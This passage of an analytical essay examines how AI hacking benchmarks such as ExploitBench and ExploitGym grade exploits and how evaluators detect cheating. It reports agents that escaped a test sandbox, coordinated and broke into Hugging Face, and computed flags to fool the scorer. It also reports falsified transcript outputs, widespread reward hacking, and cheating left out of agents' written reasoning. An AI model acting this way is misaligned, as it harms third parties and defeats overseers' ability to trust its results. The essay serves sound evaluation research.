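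The mark for control of execution is well protected. After choosing the target address, the grader makes its own record of that address read-only, so an exploit that can write to ordinary memory can't change the record. Removing that protection takes a system call, and an exploit that can make system calls of its choice already has more control than the mark requires.

For code execution, the guarantee depends on where the grader stores the expected thread name. The operating system holds the thread's actual name, which an exploit that can only write to V8's memory can't reach. The expected name has to be somewhere in the process until shutdown. If an exploit could overwrite it with the name the thread already has, the two would match even though none of the attacker's code had run, and an exploit at the whole-process tier would get the benchmark's highest mark. Lee and Brumley mention read-only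 storage only for the target address, so their description doesn't rule this out.

The published results show no sign that this happened. All 18 bugs with code execution also have the mark for redirected execution, which this trick would not produce, and so does the one success with Codex CLI. Lee's reading of the transcripts makes an unnoticed forgery in Mythos Preview's runs even less likely.

Two other routes have little to do with the bug in the task. The challenge functions add roughly 1,000 lines of code to V8's shell. A memory error in those lines would be present in all 41 tasks, so one exploit could earn credit on every task. The agent also works in the same container as the grader, separated from it by user accounts and file permissions. Getting around those would show a valuable skill in attacking operating systems, but not an ability to exploit V8. Grading on a separate machine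 would remove this route but complicate the setup. Lee and Brumley kept everything in one container so that any agent tool could use the benchmark.

### Exploits from memory and exploits of other bugs

The checks above the triggering tier don't establish which bug an exploit used. Lee and Brumley write that their checks are aligned with the intended bug by design and need no judge to filter out shortcuts. This is largely true of the comparison between builds, but they describe the memory and control checks as running only against the vulnerable build, so an exploit of a different V8 bug would also pass those checks.

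In later tests by OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra was attempting a set of newer V8 bugs in the style of ExploitBench when it found two previously unknown vulnerabilities and used them in an exploit chain. Such an exploit is more impressive than the one the task asked for, but it does not show whether the model could exploit the bug it was given.

A simple remedy could be for the grader to repeat the memory and control checks on the fixed build and withhold credit if they also succeed there. An exploit that needs the original bug for at least one step would fail on the fixed build and keep its credit. The rejected exploits would still be worth recording separately, since they may reveal unpatched flaws.

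Recalled exploits are harder to deal with. The prompt tells the model that it has no prior knowledge of any vulnerability and should ignore details it thinks it knows. Lee and Brumley argue that because the secrets change every round, the grader does not reward memorisation. That is right for memorised addresses, but a model that recalls a public exploit's method could still pass every round. They accept that models recall techniques from training, as human researchers do, and don't claim to have ruled out verbatim recall in every case.

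Two cases suggest that Mythos Preview did more than recall its training data. Lee told The Decoder that it reproduced a bug that had stumped human researchers for over a year. For another bug, CVE-2023-6702, the public exploits worked only some of the time, and Cheng and colleagues report that the model wrote one that was nearly certain to work. Lee had privately discussed the same approach with the person who wrote an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex. Both cases were chosen because they are striking, so they don't show how often the model relied on memory elsewhere. The second bug's identifier dates from 2023, although Lee and Brumley describe all 41 bugs as reported in 2024 or later. Older bugs have had more time to enter training data.

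Apart from flaky exploits, the grader misses some real abilities. Faults in V8's just-in-time compiler, which turns JavaScript into machine code as it runs, often produce wrong code without a memory error, so the crash comparison and the sanitizer miss them. The code-execution check rejects exploits that do their work on another thread. A full score also does not mean that an exploit is ready for use, because Lee and Brumley do not assess whether it would work on a slightly different version of V8 or avoid security software.

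### Newer scores and the second release

Lee and Brumley's public leaderboard ranks models by their average number of capabilities across all runs, according to Epoch AI, while the paper gives best-of-three counts. On 18 May 2026, the leaderboard listed Mythos Preview at 9.90 and 9.55 out of 16, depending on whether it received the extra messages, and GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI at 5.51.

By September, the public set was nearly useless for comparing the strongest models. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI claimed a score of 100% for the model. OpenAI's figure for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was 78.5%, according to Penligent, a security vendor. The 100% could mean that Astra achieved code execution on every bug or that it earned every possible capability mark. Mythos Preview's comparable score would be 44% on the first measure and about 62% on the second. Astra also ran with a level of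 access to its cyber abilities that ordinary users don't have.

OpenAI was concerned about contamination and built an internal set of 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on it, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the launch. Memory may not explain the whole drop from 100% to 39%, because the two sets differ in other ways. Cheng and colleagues say the public bugs come from the V8 Exploit Tracker, whose name suggests a collection chosen for exploitability. A recent bug may be rated serious before anyone has shown that it leads to code execution, and some of the 20 may not lead to it. The scoring may also differ. Since 39.0% of 20 bugs is 7.8, the figure must be an average over repeated attempts or partial scores.

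The benchmark's environments have also changed. The paper's example command uses release v8-r1, while Generality Labs' port of Lee and Brumley's benchmark uses v8-r2. Generality Labs describes the v8-r2 environments as hardened but does not list the changes or give a reason for them. They may close a gap in the grader or only add precautions, so readers can't tell whether scores from v8-r1 need correcting. Generality Labs offers settings that imitate the original benchmark but warns that they don't reproduce its environments or grading exactly.

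The port automatically gives an agent that achieves code execution 16 out of 16, even if it never demonstrated some of the other capabilities. If OpenAI scored Astra this way, code execution on all 41 bugs would be enough for 100% on either measure. By default, the port also treats a run without a valid grading call as an error instead of a zero. This keeps a broken grader from counting as a failed attack, but it also keeps a model's refusal from counting as one. A model that refused 10 of the 41 tasks and averaged 8 capabilities on the rest would score 8 if the errors were excluded and about 6 if they counted as zeros.

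## What a captured flag proves in ExploitGym

ExploitBench's checks on memory and control would also accept an exploit of the wrong bug. ExploitGym tests for this separately, with an LLM judge.

### The tasks and the targets

ExploitGym (Wang et al.) contains 898 tasks based on real vulnerabilities that developers had already fixed. Of these tasks, 520 involve ordinary programs from 161 open-source projects, 185 involve V8, and 193 involve the Linux kernel.

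The flag's location depends on the target. An ordinary program runs under an account with very few privileges, next to a small helper program that has permission to read the flag. No legitimate input can make the target start the helper, so the agent should need to take control of the target first. The V8 tasks use a similar helper, and the builders removed the shell functions that would let a script read files or start programs directly. In the kernel tasks, the agent can already run code in a confined process inside a virtual machine, but the flag is on a storage device that the process can't open without breaking out through the kernel.

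The builders also left out some programs that would have let an agent get the flag without exploiting anything. An interpreter for a scripting language, for example, may let any script read files by design, so an agent could get the flag by running commands there. The builders compiled the remaining programs without sanitizers, which would have stopped most exploits at the first memory error.

In the main results, the targets also lack several standard defences, including randomised memory addresses and the V8 sandbox, so a captured flag shows control of a weakened program. When Wang and colleagues reran the successful tasks with the defences on, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded again on 45 of its 157, GPT-5.5 on 21 of 120, GPT-5.4 on 3 of 54, and the other models on none. ExploitBench leaves Chrome's defences on, so its counts of code execution are not comparable with ExploitGym's main results.

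In one of GPT-5.4's V8 tasks, the proof of concept was five lines long and crashed only a debug build of V8. In the ordinary version it caused a harmless error message. The agent worked out what was triggering the bug, wrote a variation that read memory it shouldn't have had access to, and built on this until it could run the helper and collect the flag. The bug report dated from after the model's training data ended. With the defences back on, the model could no longer capture the flag.

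### Why the flag is not enough

The oracle compares two strings, and a match proves only that the agent has the flag. It shows that the agent ran unauthorised code only if the agent had no other way to learn the flag. To show that the agent exploited the assigned bug, it must also be true that no other bug would have worked.

Benchmark builders can make the flag harder to learn without an exploit by keeping it out of the agent's reach and making it unpredictable. They can do little to ensure that the agent exploits the intended bug, because old versions of large programs contain many others, and any bug that gives the agent enough control leads to the same flag.

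Wang and colleagues rely on the judge to catch these cases. The judge is itself an agent, because finding which bug an exploit depends on can take several steps of searching code. It receives the transcript, the materials given to the tested agent, and every file that agent produced. It should reject an exploit that uses a different bug or merely reproduces a known public exploit. The tested agents could reach only a short list of sites for installing software, so to reproduce a public exploit they would mostly have had to recall it from training.

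The judge sees only runs that have already captured the flag. It can take credit away but can't award any that the oracle refused.

### Flags and successes

| Model | Flags | Successes | Share of flags accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 67% |
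| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 78% |

Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 16 flags, or about 8%, but by 37 successes, or 31%. The lead in successes is unlikely to be luck. Of the 95 tasks on which only one of the two models succeeded, Mythos Preview succeeded on 66 and GPT-5.5 on 29. If only one model captured the flag on a similar number of tasks, the 16-flag lead could easily be due to chance, since each model attempted each task only once. The lead in successes also depends on the kind of target, as GPT-5.5 had 22 successes on the kernel and Mythos Preview had 12.

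The choice of measure affects the apparent progress from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 even more. Flags more than tripled, but successes only slightly more than doubled. Of the 145 additional flags, 79 came through bugs other than the assigned one. Lower in the table, GLM-5.1 captured more flags than Opus 4.7 but had fewer successes.

The comparison between the top-scoring models may not be entirely fair. Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, write that all models received identical prompts, but Wang and colleagues write that Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions. Extra instructions could affect how closely a model keeps to the assigned bug, and therefore how many of its flags the judge accepts.

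### Two readings of an unintended solve

Wang and colleagues read transcripts by hand to see how agents had reached the flag through other bugs, and found two patterns. Usually the agent was studying the assigned bug when it noticed a more powerful flaw nearby, for instance in code with weaker input checks, and switched to that. More rarely, the agent decided that the assigned bug could not be exploited under the given conditions and looked for a completely different way to exploit the program. Some of these agents searched the source code for new flaws, and a few used fuzzing, which runs a program on many generated inputs to see which ones break it.

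A solve that exploits a different bug does not complete the task as set. A security team that wants to know how urgently it must fix one bug learns nothing from an exploit of another. Comparisons between models are also less meaningful if each model can attack whatever it finds easiest. Wang and colleagues give these reasons for using successes as their main score.

A flag captured through an unintended bug is still evidence of attacking ability, and it may be stronger evidence than a success with the intended bug. The agent took control of the program, and if it found the flaw itself, it also did work that the proof of concept was meant to spare it. Wang and colleagues call this an important sign of capability in its own right. An attacker can use any bug that gives access to a system, so captured flags are a better guide to the danger of a break-in than successes with the intended bug.

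How much an unintended solve shows about an agent's ability depends on how the agent found the other bug. Finding an unreported flaw by fuzzing is harder than the assigned task in at least one respect, but remembering a famous bug in an old version of the program and exploiting that instead may be easier. GPT-5.5's 90 unintended solves could include both kinds. Researchers could tell many of them apart by checking whether the bug was publicly reported before the model's training cutoff, and by running the exploit against the program's latest release.

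It is also debatable whether these solves are reward hacking. If the instructions say that only the assigned bug counts, an agent that knowingly uses another bug meets the oracle's condition but ignores the purpose of the task. It has still carried out a real attack on the target, unlike an agent that finds the flag in a configuration file. Counting both simply as cheating would hide the fact that one of them exploited the target, which matters for security.

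### What a missing flag proves

A missing flag is weak evidence that a model lacks the ability to capture it. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds and GLM-5.1 refused 23. GPT-5.5 reached the two-hour limit on 36% of tasks and Mythos Preview on 24%. When Wang and colleagues gave two of the models six hours, Opus 4.6 stopped improving after about 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview kept solving more tasks well after the second hour. When they switched OpenAI's ordinary safety filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit on any task.

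Some of the tasks are also impossible. Most bugs that crash a program don't give an attacker control of it, and ExploitGym doesn't have a reference exploit for every task to prove that it can be solved. Wang and colleagues explain that exploits are extremely difficult to write, and that the lack of complete solutions at least limits contamination. ExploitGym's builders estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be exploited through the assigned bug, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a study of ExploitGym runs at OpenAI conducted with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. That would leave roughly 540 to 630 feasible tasks, and Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be 25–29% of those, compared with 17% of the whole benchmark.

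OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 says that no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks in the company's internal tests. Models had therefore solved each of the other 700 at least once, which is 70 to 160 more tasks than the estimate says are feasible. The estimate may count too few tasks as feasible. But METR also found that OpenAI ran ExploitGym without the judge, so a "correct answer" may have been just a correct flag, however the agent got it. If so, both figures could be right, and models would have solved many of the 700 only through some other bug or by cheating.

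Impossible tasks also disadvantage a model that recognises them. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after concluding that the assigned bug was not exploitable. They were presumably right on some tasks, but the benchmark cannot credit that conclusion. An agent that reached the same conclusion and then captured the flag through another bug would at least add to its flag count.

### How accurate the judges are

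Wang and colleagues gave the same prompt to two judges, GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI and Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. To test the judges, two of the researchers independently labelled 59 runs that had captured the flag, then settled their disagreements. They left out one run that both had marked as unsure. Of the remaining 58 exploits, 30 used the assigned bug and 28 did not.

The GPT-5.5 judge agreed with the experts on all 58 runs. The Claude judge agreed on 56, and in both errors it credited an exploit of an unrelated bug. These are good results for a difficult question, but the test left out a run that the experts couldn't classify, which makes it slightly easier than the judges' actual task.

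The experts checked whether an exploit reached and triggered the vulnerable code, which is a slightly easier test to pass than whether the exploit depended on the assigned bug. An exploit could pass the experts' test and still get control of the program through a second bug. So even where the judges agreed with the experts, both may have been too generous with exploits that combine bugs.

For most models, both judges scored every captured flag, and people decided the cases where the judges disagreed. The judges agreed on 294 of 313 flags, or about 94%. But Anthropic ran the tests of its own models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, and only the Claude judge scored those runs. That judge, also developed by Anthropic, was the less accurate of the two, and the runs it scored alone included those of the highest-scoring model. Wang and colleagues report no sign of favouritism, but their 28 negative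 cases, spread over several models, would be too few to reveal it.

### Correcting the top score

The expert labels allow a rough correction of Mythos Preview's 157 successes. The Claude judge wrongly credited 2 of 28 exploits of unrelated bugs, an error rate of about 7%. Let T be the number of Mythos Preview's 226 flags that really came from the assigned bug. If the judge accepted all of those and 7% of the rest, then

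T + (226 − T) × 2/28 = 157

This gives T ≈ 152, which means the judge wrongly credited about five exploits. The same calculation lowers Opus 4.6's count from 15 successes to about 13.

The error rate is uncertain because it is based on only two errors in 28 cases, which give a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 23.5%. The judge may also sometimes reject genuine successes. It rejected none of the 30 in the test, but that doesn't rule out a rejection rate as high as 10%.

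| Unrelated exploits wrongly credited | Genuine successes wrongly rejected | Corrected successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 0% | 156 |
| 7.1% | 0% | 152 |
| 23.5% | 0% | 136 |
| 7.1% | 10% | 170 |

All of this assumes that the judge was as accurate on Mythos Preview's runs as on the test sample. Those runs may have been harder to assess, because a stronger model can write more complicated exploits and combine more bugs.

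The 19 disagreements between the judges on other models' runs suggest that the correction may be too large. Wang and colleagues report that each judge gave the yes verdict in roughly half of these cases, and that the human reviewers also ruled each way about equally often. The Claude judge therefore probably made errors in both directions, which would partly cancel out in the total. The true number for Mythos Preview could be closer to 157 than to 152. Cases in which both judges were wrong would not appear among the disagreements.

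None of the corrected figures puts Mythos Preview below GPT-5.5's 120. The errors matter more near the bottom of the table, where two or three wrong verdicts could change the order. Anthropic could remove most of the doubt by having the GPT-5.5 judge read the 262 runs in which its two models captured a flag. This would take far less computation than the original tests.

### The case against judges and what ExploitGym gains from one

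Lee and Brumley argue against using LLM judges, especially for the intermediate steps of an exploit, where an agent may claim that it can read any memory address without having shown it. A judge working from text could easily mistake the claim for the ability, and the difference is critical for security.

ExploitGym checks that an agent has captured the flag before an LLM judge assesses the attack, so the agent can't persuade the judge to credit an attack that never captured it. Lee and Brumley leave out the flag check when they describe ExploitGym as giving a pass-or-fail outcome "as measured by LLM-as-a-judge". Their objection has more force against benchmarks in which the judge alone decides. According to them, one of these is Patch-to-PoC, which uses a judge to assess whether agents have reproduced bugs in the Linux kernel.

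The criticism of ExploitGym's single pass-or-fail result is fair. An agent that learns to read and write all of a program's memory but runs out of time before executing code gets no marks in ExploitGym and most of the available marks in ExploitBench. Wang and colleagues list this as a limitation of their benchmark. But the limitation comes from making code execution the only goal, and a benchmark without a judge could have it too.

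The judge makes some errors, at a low rate, but it resolves a question that ExploitBench's upper tiers leave open. This changes the results a great deal, because the judges rejected 206 of 575 flags (36%) across the seven models. Counting all 206 as successes would distort the results more than an error rate several times higher than the one measured. The judge also makes it easier to cover many kinds of target. Lee and Brumley wrote special challenge functions for one program, and doing the same for 161 projects and the Linux kernel would take an enormous amount of work.

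As with ExploitBench, rerunning each exploit on a repaired copy of the target could settle some cases without a judge, since an exploit that still works there didn't need the assigned bug. But a failed rerun would be hard to interpret in ExploitGym. An exploit written for a target without random addresses often depends on exact memory locations, which a patch can shift. It might therefore fail on the repaired copy even if it never used the assigned bug, so a judge or a person would still have to assess the failures.

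### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability on ExploitGym when agents got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report and METR's investigation both identify the evaluation as ExploitGym, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) had reported in July.

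METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages they were not supposed to be able to send, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI (2026) described in an update to its first disclosure as a prototype never intended for release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later.

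#### What happened to the flag

Even before the attack on Hugging Face, a correct flag no longer proved that an agent had exploited its target. Within hours of starting to share information, the agents worked out that a formula generated each flag from details of the task and a secret seed, which had been left at its default value. One agent captured the real flag from its target and confirmed that it matched the calculated one. After that, agents could produce the correct flag for any task without exploiting anything.

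The flag failed here because it was predictable. Generating a new string for each task doesn't help if an agent can repeat the calculation. Choosing a random seed for every run and keeping it where the agent can't read it would have prevented this.

OpenAI's setup had no judge, which made the problem worse. According to METR, agents could have earned a perfect score in that setup by submitting calculated flags, but they didn't know this. They had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a judge to check when each flag first appeared in their transcripts and reject any flag they hadn't earned. Many therefore spent their time looking for ways to make a calculated flag seem legitimate. METR did not closely examine what the agents finally submitted, so the number of false passes is unknown.

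This gives little reason to doubt the results Wang and colleagues published in May. Their judges would have detected a flag captured without a working exploit, and both patterns they found in unintended solves involved real vulnerabilities.

Relying on a judge has a weakness, because an agent that expects one has a reason to falsify its transcript. METR found false command outputs in about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed, all of them apparently small tests. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two accounts are difficult to reconcile, since METR says the false outputs were in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. Either way, a judge needs a record that the agent can't alter, just as a test-based grader needs a log that the agent can't write to.

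#### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Early press coverage repeated this, including SC Media UK's *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox*. METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it.

METR's evidence comes from the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Language models classified the agents' motives and found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. When the models had to choose a main motive for each agent, they classed about 60% as wanting to understand the scorer and about 30% as wanting solutions or transcripts. METR didn't have time to check these classifications carefully and considers the two motives hard to separate.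 For example, an agent might want another agent's transcript for the solution or for clues about how that run was scored.

Other facts support METR's account. Many agents were already convinced that their tasks were impossible, and an impossible task has no solution to steal. According to OpenAI's figures, the 198 tasks that no model had ever solved are 22% of the benchmark but made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. But OpenAI also records that agents downloaded private files belonging to CyberGym, the benchmark from which ExploitGym took many of its tasks. That looks more like a search for answers, although transcripts or data from a related benchmark could also have contained hints about scoring.

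The two accounts could both be true of most of the agents, which apparently would have used either kind of information. But they suggest different fixes. If the agents wanted solutions, builders should remove every copy of the answers an agent might reach. If they wanted to fool the scorer because their tasks had no solution, hiding the answers would not have removed the motive, and builders would need to drop the impossible tasks or give credit for a well-supported conclusion that a bug can't be exploited.

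## Detecting gamed runs and deciding how to score them

Even a sealed grader gives a copied fix the same score as an original one, so someone has to read the agent's transcript to tell them apart. ExploitGym's judge and ExploitBench's audit serve this purpose, but many benchmarks have no such step. Their users have to review the transcripts themselves and decide how to score gamed runs.

### How CAISI reviews transcripts

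Reading every transcript takes too long, and a sample can miss rare behaviour. CAISI found successful cheating in 0.3% of its Cybench logs. At that rate, a random sample of 100 transcripts has about a 74% chance of containing no cases.

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which language models review the transcripts. Each reviewer model gets the full transcript, including the agent's commands and their output, along with the original grader's score and, where one exists, the intended solution, such as the developers' patch or a reference exploit. It also gets a rubric that lists the known ways to cheat on that benchmark, gives examples of what to flag and what not to flag, and includes an "other" category for anything new.

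Three models review each transcript. For each suspected case, a model returns a category, a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. It can also mark that the cheating led directly to the success. CAISI counts a detection if the average confidence is at least 5. If a model that reports nothing counts as zero, at least two models have to flag the run, because one at full confidence would bring the average to only 3.3.

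CAISI developed the rubric over several rounds, starting with reviewers that flagged too much, such as every internet search. It did this because people can dismiss a false alarm but will probably never look at a case that no reviewer flagged. People then checked the flagged messages and refined the rubric. Disagreements between reviewers helped show which rules were unclear.

Extra information about the task made the reviewers more accurate. Without it, they struggled to tell from a transcript whether the agent had succeeded, and on hacking challenges they mistook intended solutions for shortcuts until CAISI gave them the write-ups. The method should therefore work less well on a benchmark like ExploitGym, which doesn't have a reference exploit for every task. Clearer rules in the tested agent's prompt also reduced false alarms.

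CAISI also recommends publishing transcripts, or at least the review method, so that outsiders can look for problems the evaluator missed. SWE-bench hosts the logs of leaderboard submissions, so its users could later check how much the git history leak had affected the results.

### AISI's study of five models

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), applies a similar method to hacking tasks that AISI runs to test AI models. In each task, the agent has to find a flag in a simulated environment, for example by exploiting a vulnerability. AISI counts an action as cheating if it is outside the task's scope or breaks its explicit rules, and the agent takes it to reach the goal by a shortcut the task wasn't meant to permit. The definition doesn't require deceptive intent, and the study counts failed attempts too.

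An LLM monitor read each model's reasoning and actions and judged whether the model had cheated at any point. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the rates from AISI's charts. It gives a count only for GPT-5.4, which tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs. The other counts below assume 475 runs for every model.

| Model | Runs with a cheating attempt | Approximate count |
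|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 67 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 43 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 37 |

On that assumption, the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is too large to plausibly be due to chance, but the order of the three OpenAI models could easily be. AISI found no clear trend with capability and thinks training methods matter more. In one run, AISI had accidentally made the task impossible, and the model was so persistent that it tried to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure from an outside service and set off a security alert.

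AISI calls its rates lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts. It had tested the monitor on examples of cheating that people had identified, which can show how often it misses known kinds of cheating but not unfamiliar ones. The rates are lower bounds only if false alarms don't outnumber missed attempts. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms.

Asking the models was not a reliable alternative. They didn't consistently acknowledge their attempts, and described these attempts as wrong less than half the time. Some presented a prohibited action as allowed, which AISI says may have been a genuine misunderstanding.

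The models' written reasoning also didn't always reveal the cheating. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the unauthorised action in 40% of its cheating cases. Opus 4.7, which adjusts how much reasoning it writes, wrote no reasoning for the action in 87% of cases. A reviewer that reads only the reasoning would miss these cases, so it also needs to see the commands.

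These rates can't be subtracted from a benchmark score, because many of the attempts may have failed. AISI says it manually reviews the transcripts behind all its published capability results and that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated in them undetected. Manual review gives stronger assurance than an automated monitor alone. But reviewers can also miss a shortcut that resembles ordinary work, so the claim covers only cheating that AISI could recognise.

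### Unearned passes and proven reward hacking

AISI's monitor checks for broken rules, but an agent can also earn an undeserved point without breaking any. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) distinguish these two cases in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*. They reviewed 3,810 passing runs from five benchmarks, including SWE-bench Pro, which comes from their own company, Scale AI.

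They call a pass unearned if the solution doesn't show the ability that the task was meant to test. They count an unearned pass as reward hacking only if direct evidence shows that the agent used a specific way to bypass or mislead the evaluation, knowingly chose to do so, and affected the graded result or intended to. They don't require separate proof of intent if the act is deceptive in itself.

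In one proven case of reward hacking, the task disclosed the first six characters of the correct answer, and the agent invented a constant, with no basis in the task, that produced an answer starting with those characters. By contrast, an agent on a research task received only the introduction to a web page and then claimed that the page confirmed its answer. The agent had probably made this up, but the transcript didn't show that it was trying to exploit the grader, so Luo and colleagues classed the pass as unearned but not as reward hacking.

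A fixed program first searches each run for signs of gaming, such as commands that read the git history. One language model then gives a verdict, and a second tries to overturn it. If they disagree, a different model decides. This last step changed the verdict in 7.9% of cases.

To check this procedure, two of the researchers labelled 39 runs by hand. They agreed on 31, and the procedure matched them on all 31. Like the test of ExploitGym's judges, this comparison leaves out the cases that people found hard to classify. Even on the easier cases, the procedure could still have a true error rate of about 10%, because 31 runs is a small sample.

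The table gives the results for SWE-bench Pro, counted by task. The last column subtracts both kinds of unearned pass from the total.

| Model | Tasks | Passed | Reward hacking | Other unearned | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70 | 66 | 22 | 0 | 44 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 70 | 52 | 39 | 0 | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70 | 36 | 4 | 0 | 32 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 104 | 2 | 29 | 73 |
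| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 104 | 71 | 2 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 104 | 96 | 0 | 4 | 92 |

Fable 5 passed more tasks than its successor, Fable 5.1, but had fewer than half as many legitimate passes. GPT-5.6 Sol likewise passed more tasks than GPT-6 Astra but had about a third as many legitimate passes. Both kinds of unearned pass matter. GPT-5.1 Codex had almost no proven reward hacking, but 30% of its passes were unearned, so counting only proven hacking would make nearly all its passes look legitimate.

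Luo and colleagues matched sets of passed tasks between models and found that the rate of proven hacking rose from 24% for Opus 4.7 to 73% for Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 passed fewer tasks, but that does not fully explain the fall, because Fable 5 had hacked 24 of the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed.

These rates are a poor measure of how inclined each model is to cheat. The runs didn't all have the same access to the git history or the internet, so the newest models may have had fewer chances to cheat, and Luo and colleagues don't attribute the drop to better alignment for that reason. Opus 4.7 also had three attempts at each task while the others had one, and a task counts as hacked if any passing attempt was hacked. Both older OpenAI models passed all 104 of their tasks, which is implausible for an ordinary sample of a benchmark this difficult. The sample may have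 favoured tasks they had already passed, so the counts shouldn't be extrapolated to all of SWE-bench Pro.

Proven hacking was much rarer on the other four benchmarks. On the matched tasks, it ranged from 0% to 3.8% on MCP Atlas, which tests the use of online tools, and from 0% to 12.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The high rates on SWE-bench Pro came mostly from the fixes in the git history.

### Tests that can recognise a shortcut automatically

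Reviewing ordinary transcripts always requires someone to judge what the agent was doing. Researchers can avoid much of this judgement by planting a shortcut and recording whether the agent takes it.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) added an "admin" folder containing the reference solution and the grader's tests to each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. It also added a program that logged every time the agent opened or changed one of those files. Five models attempted every task under five different prompts. One prompt contained no warning, and the other four added increasingly precise instructions.

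| Model | No warning | Avoid unintended solutions | Avoid an information leak | Don't open solutions or tests | Don't read the admin folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |

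A general instruction to avoid unintended solutions roughly halved the rate for four of the models. Evaluators can always give this instruction, but more precise ones require them to know what the leak is, in which case they could remove it. Gemini opened the files more often with the general warning than without it, though the difference could be chance. It still read the folder in 16.3% of runs when the prompt named the folder and forbade reading it. GLM-5.2 reasoned that the same prompt allowed it to run the files as long as it didn't read them.

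The log records that an agent opened a file, but not why it did so or whether the contents helped. An agent could open the file while searching every file in its working directory for a word, so the rates may include runs that weren't reward hacking. Roth and colleagues consider the rates lower bounds on reward hacking. They describe the detection as sound but incomplete, because every recorded access really happened but the log doesn't record any other kind of cheating.

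It's also debatable whether opening the files broke a rule when the prompt contained no warning. Roth and colleagues say a note in the folder indicates that agents should not explore it, but the text they publish only explains what the solutions and tests are for. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 told the user in its final report that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the work without it. The results with warnings are better evidence of rule-breaking.

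With the general warning in place, agents opened the files more often on harder tasks. Half of the first accesses came in the first quarter of the run. Many agents therefore seem to have used the files when they came across them rather than as a last resort.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) uses fixed rules to search the logs for known signs of cheating, such as reading data about the answers or editing protected files. Thaman says the shortcuts came from copying common practice, such as leaving the checking script and those data where the agent can read them, rather than being planted. Among 13 models, all now old, the rate of detected cheating ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. On harder versions of the tasks with the same shortcuts, every model's rate rose, with the two Claude models reaching 1.8% and 1.2%.

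Thaman tested a better-protected environment, but not an instruction against cheating. Measures such as restricting access to files and checking each step reduced the average cheating rate from 6.5% to 0.8%. The success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%, so the protection did not noticeably hinder honest work.

Fixed rules give less certainty than a log of planted files. When Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand, three were false alarms in which the agent had listed a folder's contents but not used them. A check of 50 unflagged runs found no missed cases, but a sample that small is compatible with the rules missing cheating in up to about 6% of unflagged runs, which is nearly as high as the average rate they detected.

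ImpossibleBench, the source of the "impossible" tasks that NIST described, makes detection even simpler. Its tests contradict the written specification, so any solution that passes must violate it. Roth and colleagues ran four of their models on it, and each passed between 78% and 100% of the impossible tasks. Whether passing is cheating depends on the instructions, because a programmer who hasn't been told whether the tests or the specification takes priority might reasonably assume that the tests show what the user wants.

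The results also differ too much between tests to support a single "cheating rate" for a model. Of the four models, GLM-5.2 opened the planted files most often but passed the fewest impossible tasks. On EvilGenie, another test of reward hacking in programming, none of the four cheated in more than 2 of 100 attempts. A low rate on a planted shortcut therefore doesn't justify skipping the transcript review on a different benchmark.

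### Three scores for the same model

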